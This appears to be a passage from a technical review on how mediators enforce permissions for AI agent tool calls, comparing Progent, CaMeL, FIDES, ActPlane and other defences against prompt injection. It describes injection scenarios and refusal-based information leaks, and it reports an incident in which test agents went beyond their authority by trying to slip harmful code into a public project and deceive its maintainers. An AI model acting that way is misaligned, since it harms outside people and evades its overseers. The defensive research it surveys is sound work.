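The mediator then normalises the call, or puts it into a standard form, because model providers format tool calls differently and some send the arguments in pieces. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a mediator for programming agents that turns every call into an identifier, a tool name and a structured input before checking anything. Normalising also has to establish what the values mean, since a mediator that treats 500 euros as $500 can't reliably enforce a $500 limit.

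Next, the mediator gathers the context it needs, such as the list of suppliers and the payments made so far, and evaluates the policy. The order of the rules can change the result. Metis first checks whether the user has restricted the agent to planning, so that an old permission to edit files can't override that restriction. It then applies fixed checks on sensitive files, followed by the user's own rules and then limits on which folders the agent may use.

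The mediator may allow the call, refuse it, ask a person, or change it, for example by turning the payment into a draft that someone else has to release. If the agent proposes several calls at once, Metis waits for the answers to all its questions before running any of the calls. A refusal goes back to the model as an error message, and the agent can try something else.

Finally, the mediator logs what happened. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to whoever authorised it and to contest it afterwards. To support this, the log must include the call, the permissions in force at the time, and the rule that determined the decision.

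### An agent with $500 to spend

The decision is a function of three things:

$$D(a, P, h) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{change}, \text{refuse}, \text{ask}\}$$

Here *a* is the proposed action with its arguments, *P* is the set of permissions for the task, and *h* is the history of the run so far. Mediation is dynamic when the mediator can decide differently about the same action in another task or later in the same run.

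Suppose the expenses agent may pay suppliers on a list *S*, up to $500 in total. Once it has read an email from a stranger, it loses the right to pay without a person's approval. Write *T*(*h*) for the total the mediator has already allowed. For a payment of *x* dollars to supplier *s*, the policy is

$$D(\text{pay}(s,x), P, h) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if } s \notin S \text{ or } T(h) + x > 500 \\ \text{ask} & \text{otherwise, if } h \text{ includes a stranger's email} \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

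| Proposed action | What the mediator finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Northside Paper $180 | Listed, total $180 | Allow |
| Pay Northside Paper $350 | Listed, but the total would be $530 | Refuse |
| Pay an unlisted courier $40 | Not on the list | Refuse |
| Read an email from a stranger | The task permits reading | Allow, and withdraw the right to pay |
| Pay Northside Paper $60 | Listed, total would be $240, but the agent has read a stranger's email | Ask a person |

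The second payment would pass if the mediator checked each call in isolation, since $350 is less than $500. The last payment may be legitimate, but the rule applies whether or not the email contained an injection, so the mediator doesn't have to detect one. Tracking where each piece of data came from would allow a more precise rule. The drawback is that anyone who can email the agent can stop it from paying on its own. To avoid this, the company could have the agent make its payments before it opens the mail, or give the mail to a separate agent.

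The $500 limit is a quota, and its designer has to decide what happens when a payment fails. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and mediator that deduct from the quota before the tool runs and never refund the deduction. This is sensible for payments, because after a timeout it may be unclear whether the money left the account. However, a payment that never went through still counts against the limit. Dyad, an open-source program for building apps, instead refunds its message quota when a message fails.

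Approvals can also expire. In Agenra, a reviewer's approval covers one exact call and works only once. If the agent edits a summary after the reviewer has approved sending it, the agent needs a new approval. A time limit would also prevent a morning approval for Northside's $60 from authorising a payment that night. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that some commercial coding agents, including Copilot CLI and Codex, offer both one-off approvals and broader permissions that last for the session or longer.

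### Who writes the policy?

A person could write the expenses policy by hand because the job it covers stays the same, but an agent that gets a new job every few minutes needs new permissions for each one.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the rules. The model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the task should need, with conditions on their arguments. Ordinary program code then checks each call against the list. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the code blocks any call that no rule covers.

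The model also proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to widen. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails then contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider, which would require widening the policy again.

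To tell the two kinds of change apart, Progent uses a solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval; otherwise the change takes effect automatically. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, even if an injection causes the model to write a malicious policy. But the solver can't distinguish a legitimate widening of permissions from a malicious one, so the approver has to, and in the example both originate in an email.

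*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets the policy before the agent starts work and does not change it afterwards. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions and records of ordinary tasks and successful attacks. A solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would permit something that a stated safety condition forbids, and people review the final rules. During a run, a language model chooses from set options to record certain facts about each tool call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Program code then applies the rules to those facts. If the model labels an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the code can apply the rules correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

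Agenra keeps language models out of the mediator. The application's developers write the policy, and every action must fall within two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application. The main example, which is close to the office assistant's job, is to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The policy requires the text to come from a tool that removes private fields and the address to come from a designated directory. Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove properties of the central checking code.

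| | Policy author | Language model's role in mediation | Proved guarantee | Trust assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model for each task, with optional human rules | Writes and updates the policy | Permissions never widen without approval | The user's request, the first policy and the approver |
| ActGov | A language model, with human review before use | Drafts the policy, then fills in facts about each call | The rules meet the stated safety conditions for every combination of facts | The facts filled in, and the choice of safety conditions |
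| Agenra | The application's developers | None | Actions stay within both lists and their quotas, and each approval works once | Tool descriptions, data labels, the directory, reviewers and the surrounding Python code |

All three guarantees concern whether the mediator follows its policy, not whether the policy suits the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this point, because its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. An attacker may also succeed using only permitted calls. For example, Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent an attacker from tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid options.

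### Results against fixed attacks

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success stayed about the same on both.

In these tests the mediator approved every widening automatically, to simulate a careless user. The proved guarantee therefore gave very little protection, and the results mostly show how well a language model can write policies. Even a policy written from the user's request and never updated reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed widening, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were widenings, so the reviewer had few to check.

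ActGov's evaluation includes a re-run of Progent with newer models. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov, policy prepared on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0.0% |
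| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, policy prepared on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The newer model resists these attacks fairly well without a mediator, so the mediator has less to prevent. In about 6% of attacked runs on AgentDojo, ActGov stopped an attack that would have succeeded, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 12 percentage points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much damage each one does.

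The comparison on AgentDyn also gives ActGov an advantage. Its policy came from half of the benchmark's pairings of tasks and attacks, so it may already have covered many of the tasks in the test half. People also reviewed that policy, whereas Progent had to write a policy from each request as it arrived. When ActGov used a policy from the other benchmark, it still blocked every attack, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work.

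Changing the model that wrote the policy had a similar effect. In a version without human review, ActGov's attack success rate on AgentDyn stayed below 1% with all three models that Zhang and colleagues tried. Task success was 53.3% with policies written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 30% with those written by the other two. So in these tests, poor policies mainly reduced the number of tasks completed. An attacker who adapts to the policy might still find mistakes that allow harmful actions.

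### When refusals raise task success

Mediation doesn't always reduce task success. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026), Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested four simple checks on the airline tasks in tau2-bench. The booking tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. In 78% of its failures, the unprotected agent left a wrong booking and no error message.

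Each check is a short program that reads the booking database before the agent changes anything. One check refuses a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team did not repeat that test.

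Success rose because a forbidden change to a booking usually makes the task fail. A refusal prevents the change and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try again. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one of the tasks, the user lies to get a forbidden cancellation, but the check reads the database, so the lie doesn't affect it. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16.

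The checks varied a lot in quality. In an audit, the cancellation check refused 161 calls and was right every time, while the baggage check refused 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. Some correct refusals didn't help the agent. In one task, the same check kept refusing its calls and it never finished.

Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on only one set of airline tasks. Similar checks brought no improvement in a retail version, where the shop's tools already enforced their own rules. The system also lets a call through if the check crashes. This avoids needless refusals but would be a poor choice where someone might crash the check on purpose.

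### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Refusing actions can enforce only certain kinds of rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a monitor that sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can stop the program. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties.

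The argument is fairly short. When the monitor stops a run, it has seen only the opening steps, so it would also stop every other run that opens the same way. If it is never to stop a good run, all of those runs must be bad. And if it is to catch every bad run, each one must become recognisably bad after some finite number of steps. Let *G* be the set of runs that the rule permits. Then for every run *σ*,

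$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin G$$

where *σ*<sub>≤*i*</sub> is the first *i* steps of the run and *τ* is any continuation. In words, a run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

A monitor can enforce the rule "Never pay an unlisted supplier" by blocking any payment that would break it. It can't enforce "Pay every valid invoice eventually" by blocking actions, because an agent that hasn't paid an invoice yet might still do so.

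A monitor also cannot enforce "a stranger's email must not influence payments", because checking for influence would require comparing the run with another in which the email was different. The expenses policy instead forbids unapproved payments after the model has read a stranger's email, which a monitor can enforce. This rule is stricter than necessary, so it also holds up harmless payments.

Schneider's monitor can only stop a run. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that a monitor that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce more policies. A mediator that changes calls has some of that extra power, but it still can't make a language model finish its task.

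### Permissions wider than the task

A mediator can apply its policy perfectly and still allow far too much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an example in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, the institute ran a security challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious were attempts to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

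The institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and nobody had told them not to use it for anything else. The agents did not break out of their test environment. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the problem as capability broader than the agent's intended authority.

Least privilege would have meant allowing the necessary downloads and blocking everything else. This is hard because people share tools on GitHub, the same code-hosting site where the agents misbehaved, so the policy would have to distinguish downloading from posting. The institute is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

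The figures don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some runs misled the agent into believing it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. The 19 actions also weren't independent. Seventeen came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most of the 19 belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent.

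Adjusting a policy later can cause new mistakes. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, with the permissions listed in that order. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the mediator counts this against the first permission that fits, which is now the one needed for B. The mediator will then block a legitimate deletion of B but allow a harmful second deletion of A.

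Agenra includes a checker that tests whether a policy revision would break existing jobs. Of 51 revisions that the team wrote, it approved all 21 that kept existing jobs working and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that passes can still be unsafe. For example, one that lets the agent send a report twice would pass because it doesn't break any existing job.

### Refusals that strand users

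A correct refusal can also leave the user worse off. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) imagine an assistant renting a flat for someone. It pays a holding deposit, as permitted, but the letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. The mediator blocks the transfer and ends the process. The user keeps their data private but loses the deposit and the flat. A person handling the application could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

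Bhatia and Neuman suggest attaching a remedy to each permission when the system issues it, such as cancelling a pending charge if a later step fails. Where nothing can undo the loss, they want the mediator to explain the choice to the user before ending the process. They have not tested either idea, and the user may be asleep when the question arrives. They also worry that if mistakes become easy to undo, developers will take less care to prevent them.

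### Approval by habit

Asking a person works only if the person pays attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files, and found that problems with the user's review of actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some users do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a command to run a set-up script can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

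People may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

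Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of their work. Even in the last tenth, only 42.4% of reviews ended in approval. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, so the study is only indirect evidence about how people treat prompts.

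Most ways of reducing the number of prompts give up some security. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs. A user who chooses "always allow" sees fewer prompts but widens the agent's permissions without much thought. Approving a whole plan takes less time than approving each step. The only design said to combine few prompts with high security asks the user only about risky actions, and the paper found no commercial product that used it.

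*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. An expenses agent might then save a draft payment without asking, but stop before sending money it can't get back. The mediator would need information about which actions are reversible, and that again depends on someone describing the tools correctly.

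## Can permissions follow where the data came from?

They can, and systems that track the origin of data have stopped nearly all the prompt injections in standard tests. However, agents using these systems complete fewer tasks, often far fewer. Tracking origin helps because an attacker may be able to choose a value inside a permitted call, which rules that check one call at a time can miss. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to Bob, using the address in his last email. The task requires sending an email, so the policy permits it. If an attacker wrote the text containing the address, the agent still makes a permitted call, but the report goes to a stranger.

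An exact list of permitted addresses would prevent this, but the user asked the agent to look up the address because it wasn't on any list. The expenses policy's rule about strangers' emails avoids the problem, but it also holds up payments unrelated to the email.

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. They argue that to prevent this, a mediator needs a record of who gave the agent its authority and a record of where the content behind the proposed action came from.

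### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as a program uses the data. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels most often record integrity (whether the data is trusted) and confidentiality (who may read it).

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, and a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

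$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

and *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read the meeting notes, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the budget, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If a stranger could have edited the notes, the summary is untrusted too.

The mediator checks the labels just before a tool call. A strict policy for sending document *z* to address *a* would be

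$$\text{allow} \iff a \text{ is trusted and } a \in R(z)$$

The trust condition stops an outsider from choosing the recipient. The secrecy condition stops the document from reaching anyone who isn't allowed to read it, even if an injection has taken control of the agent.

### How CaMeL sends a document

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies these checks to agents. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in the pattern that the DeepMind team had pointed out. An injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address,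 which the privileged model will then use.

CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. In the example with Bob, the privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value:

| Step in the program | Result | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
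| Fetch Bob's last email | Email text | No | User, Bob |
| Have the quarantined model find his address | Address | No, because it came from the email | User, Bob |
| Fetch the report | Report | Yes | User, Bob, Carol |
| Send the report to the address | Policy check before sending | | |

Suppose an injection in the email makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The privileged model wrote the program before the agent fetched the email, so the injection can't change the program to add another recipient or delete files. But it has changed the address the program will use.

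If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to approve the address. It would do the same for Bob's real address, since that came from the same email. If the policy only requires that the recipient may read the report, the interpreter allows Bob's address without asking the user and rejects the attacker's. But if an injection substituted the address of Carol, who may also read the report, the interpreter would send it to her instead of Bob.

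Willison argues for this approach mainly because it does not depend on recognising attacks. He considers a detector that catches 99% of injections inadequate, because attackers will search for the other 1%.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

The newest tests of CaMeL support the security claim. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several specialised agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The tests used no data policies, so the reduction came from fixing the plan in advance.

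Most of the improvement was in older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in this benchmark rather than general immunity.

The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent summarised job applications from a database and asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator included the summary in its instruction, which the second agent treated as coming from a trusted user. An injection in the database therefore reached the second agent's planner, which added a step to email an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions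 and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. After this change, no attack on the benchmark succeeded.

The drop in completed tasks is much larger. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL lowered agents' task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Passing instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes the program before reading any data. For example, an agent without CaMeL can add a step when a search result shows that the task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program.

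Tests on the ordinary version of AgentDojo also found low task success:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59.
- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. They tested only runs without attacks and did not include an unprotected agent for comparison.
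- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on. Randori, an agent that enforces its own information-flow rules, completed roughly twice as many.

The completion rates, from 30% to 51%, are hard to compare because the set-ups differed. Two of the three also come from work that presents a competing system, whose developers had less reason to tune CaMeL. All three tests still show a considerable loss, and *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes much of it to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL blocked at least 17 harmless tasks. Another 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model might reduce these failures.

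Some jobs don't suit a fixed program. *Kairos* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks for this reason. With an emailed to-do list, like the one in Progent's example, the planner can't write the whole program without seeing the list.

### When everything becomes untrusted

An agent could instead plan as it goes and carry one label for its whole conversation, but that label only gets stricter, a problem researchers call label creep. After the agent reads one web page, everything it does might depend on that page, so the mediator has to treat every later action as untrusted.

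*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured its drawbacks and proposed a remedy called FIDES. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, for instance to forward three emails as a message.

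When the planner needs information from the text, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight options at most three, so neither can carry a planted instruction. The attacker may still be able to make the answer wrong and cause an unwanted meeting. The planner can also read the stored text in full, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted.

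Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, one label for the conversation | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

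FIDES recovered only part of the performance lost to label creep, and on travel tasks it did worse than the simpler design. The policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding text in variables helped little, and the model struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better and raised travel success from 41% to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

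No real attack succeeded with the policy on, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. (AgentDojo counted a few attacks as successful with the policy on, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and found that the policy had blocked the action or that the action was one it permitted.) The labels in this test were unusually good, though. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, and a developer labelling a new tool has no such list of attacks. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often developers will get them right.

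*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with label creep by hiding data the agent doesn't need for its next step. Developers label parts of each message and tool result. Before each step, a screener picks the parts that seem relevant, and the software combines their labels and masks any part whose label is stricter than the result. If the agent has read a suspicious web page but is now answering a question about the user's calendar, the software can mask the page and treat the step as trusted.

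The screener is either a language model or a small neural network, and both make mistakes. If it wrongly leaves out the web page, the agent can't see the page, so the page can't influence the next step. This error may make the task fail, but it doesn't let an injection through. If the screener includes too much, the label becomes stricter than it needs to be and the user gets an unnecessary question.

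| | Source of the labels | What the planner sees | When the policy forbids a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Rules for each tool's output | The request and tool descriptions | The interpreter refuses, or asks the user |
| FIDES | Code around each tool, which can label separate fields | Trusted results, with variable names for the rest | The software refuses and tells the planner |
| RTBAS | Developers, who label parts of messages and results | The parts whose labels fit the next step | The software asks the user |

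When there were no attacks, RTBAS lowered task success on AgentDojo by 10% or 7.4%, depending on the screener. Success fell most on Slack tasks, to 33% at best, because many of them involve acting on text from untrusted websites. The software skipped every forbidden call in these tests, but a real user could have approved some of them.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data to measure how often RTBAS would interrupt the user. With the language model as the screener, RTBAS prompted the user needlessly in 3 tasks, compared with 11 for a system that prompted before every call. It failed to prompt the user in 4 tasks where it should have. With so few tasks, these figures are only a rough guide.

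### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first control-flow integrity. Let *p* be the program that the planner writes from trusted information, and let *r* be everything the tools return while it runs. Then

$$\text{calls}(r) \in \text{Paths}(p) \quad \text{for every } r$$

Whatever an attacker writes, the agent makes only a sequence of calls that the program already allowed for. Every call also satisfies the policy, which compares the call's arguments with their labels.

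An attacker may still choose between paths in the program. If the program deletes a calendar event when an email says the meeting is off, anyone who can send such an email can trigger the deletion without breaking the guarantee. An attacker can also change the content of a permitted message, for instance by making the quarantined model write a misleading summary. A policy could require trusted content as well, but the agent could then no longer send summaries of outside text.

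Labels can also miss an indirect influence. Suppose the program sets a refund to $200 if an email mentions damage and to $0 if it doesn't. Both numbers come from the trusted program, but the email determines which one applies. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such dependencies, so it can label a value as trusted when untrusted text determined it. FIDES has a similar gap. It restricts direct flows of secret data, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer part of the secret. Costa and colleagues decided against closing this gap because the agent could then use hardly any outside tools after reading something secret.

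The guarantee also assumes that the user is honest and careful about what they paste into a request. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, one injection went untracked because it was in text that the user had written, which the system labelled as trusted. The guarantee further assumes that tool results are labelled correctly and that each tool respects the labels. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends the user a private message and then reads it back with a tool that labels all sent messages as public. The message loses its private label even though every call followed the policy.

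Researchers disagree about whether to trust the descriptions that come with tools. CaMeL and FIDES treat them as trusted, and CaMeL's planner relies on them to write its program. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives them the lowest trust level, below ordinary web text, because a malicious tool provider can alter them. Trusting the descriptions is reasonable for a company that writes its own tools, but much riskier for an agent that finds new tools on the internet. All these systems assume that the agent can act only through the tool calls they check.

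Finally, someone has to write policies that match what the user wants. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds writing them hard and is nervous about expecting ordinary users to do it.

CaMeL has the whole program before the first call, which makes some additional policies possible, including rules that Schneider's monitor can't enforce, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues reject programs that break such rules by using a model checker, software that examines every possible path through a simplified version of a program. Their system caught all seven of their handwritten unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap is expected because they chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. The check can't ensure that a tool works when the agent calls it, so a ticket might stay open.

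### What a refusal gives away

Labels follow data, but an agent also learns something from a refusal. Suppose an injection makes an agent request a colleague's disciplinary record, and the mediator replies that the agent lacks permission. This reply suggests that the record exists, and the agent could mention that in a permitted message to an outsider. The message would carry no secret label because the agent never received any protected data. One refusal reveals little, but an attacker could use a series of them to learn which records exist and which are protected.

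Chinaei calls this causality laundering. CaMeL has a related problem because it retries when a program fails. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, failures that depend on the policy can reveal information over repeated attempts. The version that Peters-Gill and colleagues built doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak.

Chinaei's defence, called ARM, keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. After a refusal, ARM links the agent's next call to that refusal, because the refusal may have influenced it. ARM refuses any call with such a link in its history. The check takes less than a millisecond and needs no language model.

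Chinaei tested ARM on just three attack scenarios, all written by hand, and compared it with a deliberately simple baseline that checks only whether a value has appeared earlier in the run. One scenario involved a refusal, another involved untrusted data that had passed through a second tool, and the third involved a contact record with a trusted name but an untrusted address. FIDES already tracks the kinds of data in the last two, so only the refusal scenario is really new. ARM blocked all three attacks and the baseline blocked none. The test used no language model and did not measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls.

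That rate could be high, because an honest agent often responds to a refusal by trying something else, as agents did in the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM may block harmless calls and may miss an attack in which the agent passes the information through several steps before sending it. A simpler precaution would be to give the same reply whether a record is forbidden or doesn't exist. This would reveal less to an attacker, but an honest agent would no longer know whether to ask for permission or look elsewhere.

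## Which actions does a mediator see?

A mediator can check only the actions that cross its enforcement point, and most current products miss much of what an agent can do. Suppose the expenses agent can write and run small programs as well as call the payment tool. Its mediator checks every call to that tool against the supplier list and the $500 limit. If one of the agent's programs contacts the payment service directly, the mediator receives nothing to check, and the payment goes through even though the policy is correct.

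Coverage is the share of an agent's possible action paths that cross an enforcement point. Complete mediation would mean full coverage, which depends on where an organisation places its enforcement points, not on how good its rules are.

### Where to put the check

Many tools run on tool servers, separate programs that the harness contacts over a network or on the same computer. A gateway relays the harness's requests to these servers and checks them. It can read the tool's name and arguments, but only for requests routed through it. A check built into the harness also covers tools that run inside the harness, and it can use the conversation that led to the call. Some systems instead run a policy engine in the agent's own process, just before each call takes effect. Progent, CaMeL and FIDES work roughly this way.

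The lowest place to put a mediator is the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel handles programs' system calls, so a check there can also catch what a tool does after it starts. But a kernel record might show only that a program opened a particular file, without the user's request or the tool call that led to it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) lists "exactly three" places to intercept an action and leaves out the kernel. Two match the harness and the gateway. The third is the connection to the model provider, where a check has to reconstruct each tool call from raw network messages.

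Cloud companies also check permissions at their own end. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure can limit the kinds of tools or services an agent may use. But Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent's credential doesn't show which user's task justifies a particular call.

### Following an action into the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mediator built for the Linux kernel. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code (saving it to the project's history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit. Small programs attached to the kernel at points called hooks record when the agent edits a source file, when the test command finishes successfully and when a commit starts. The rule still applies if the agent puts the commit inside a script, whereas a check on tool calls might receive only the instruction to run the script.

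ActPlane labels processes, files and network addresses, and passes the labels on when one process starts another or reads a file. A rule can then stop any process that has read a password file from connecting to an outside address. FIDES instead labels tool calls and their results.

The agent can write some of the rules itself, because it often knows details that a rule needs, such as which command runs the tests. It can only add restrictions, and any rule loaded before it started stays in force.

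Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real projects on 190 recorded runs, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that check tool calls, including FIDES. It also wrongly interrupted 18 of the 76 runs that followed the rules, mostly because a rule was too broad. By design, two-thirds of the violations took an indirect route, such as a script, so the gap shows how much tool-call checks can miss but not how often agents take such routes in ordinary work.

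The agent also needs to be told why the kernel refused an action. When ActPlane gave a reason, agents went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the refusal came without one. With 32 rules loaded, the checks slowed recorded agent work by 1.9%.

On a separate set of 361 safety tasks, an unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, or changes inside a separate service that ActPlane's hooks did not cover. ActPlane guarantees a check only for events that reach a hook, so its coverage depends on which hooks its developers have installed.

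### Fifteen paths and eight designs

To measure coverage, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Three are calls to a tool server, one over HTTP and two over different kinds of local connection. On other paths, the agent starts a program, connects to the network directly or delegates work to another agent. The team drew up the list with help from two AI models and may have missed some paths.

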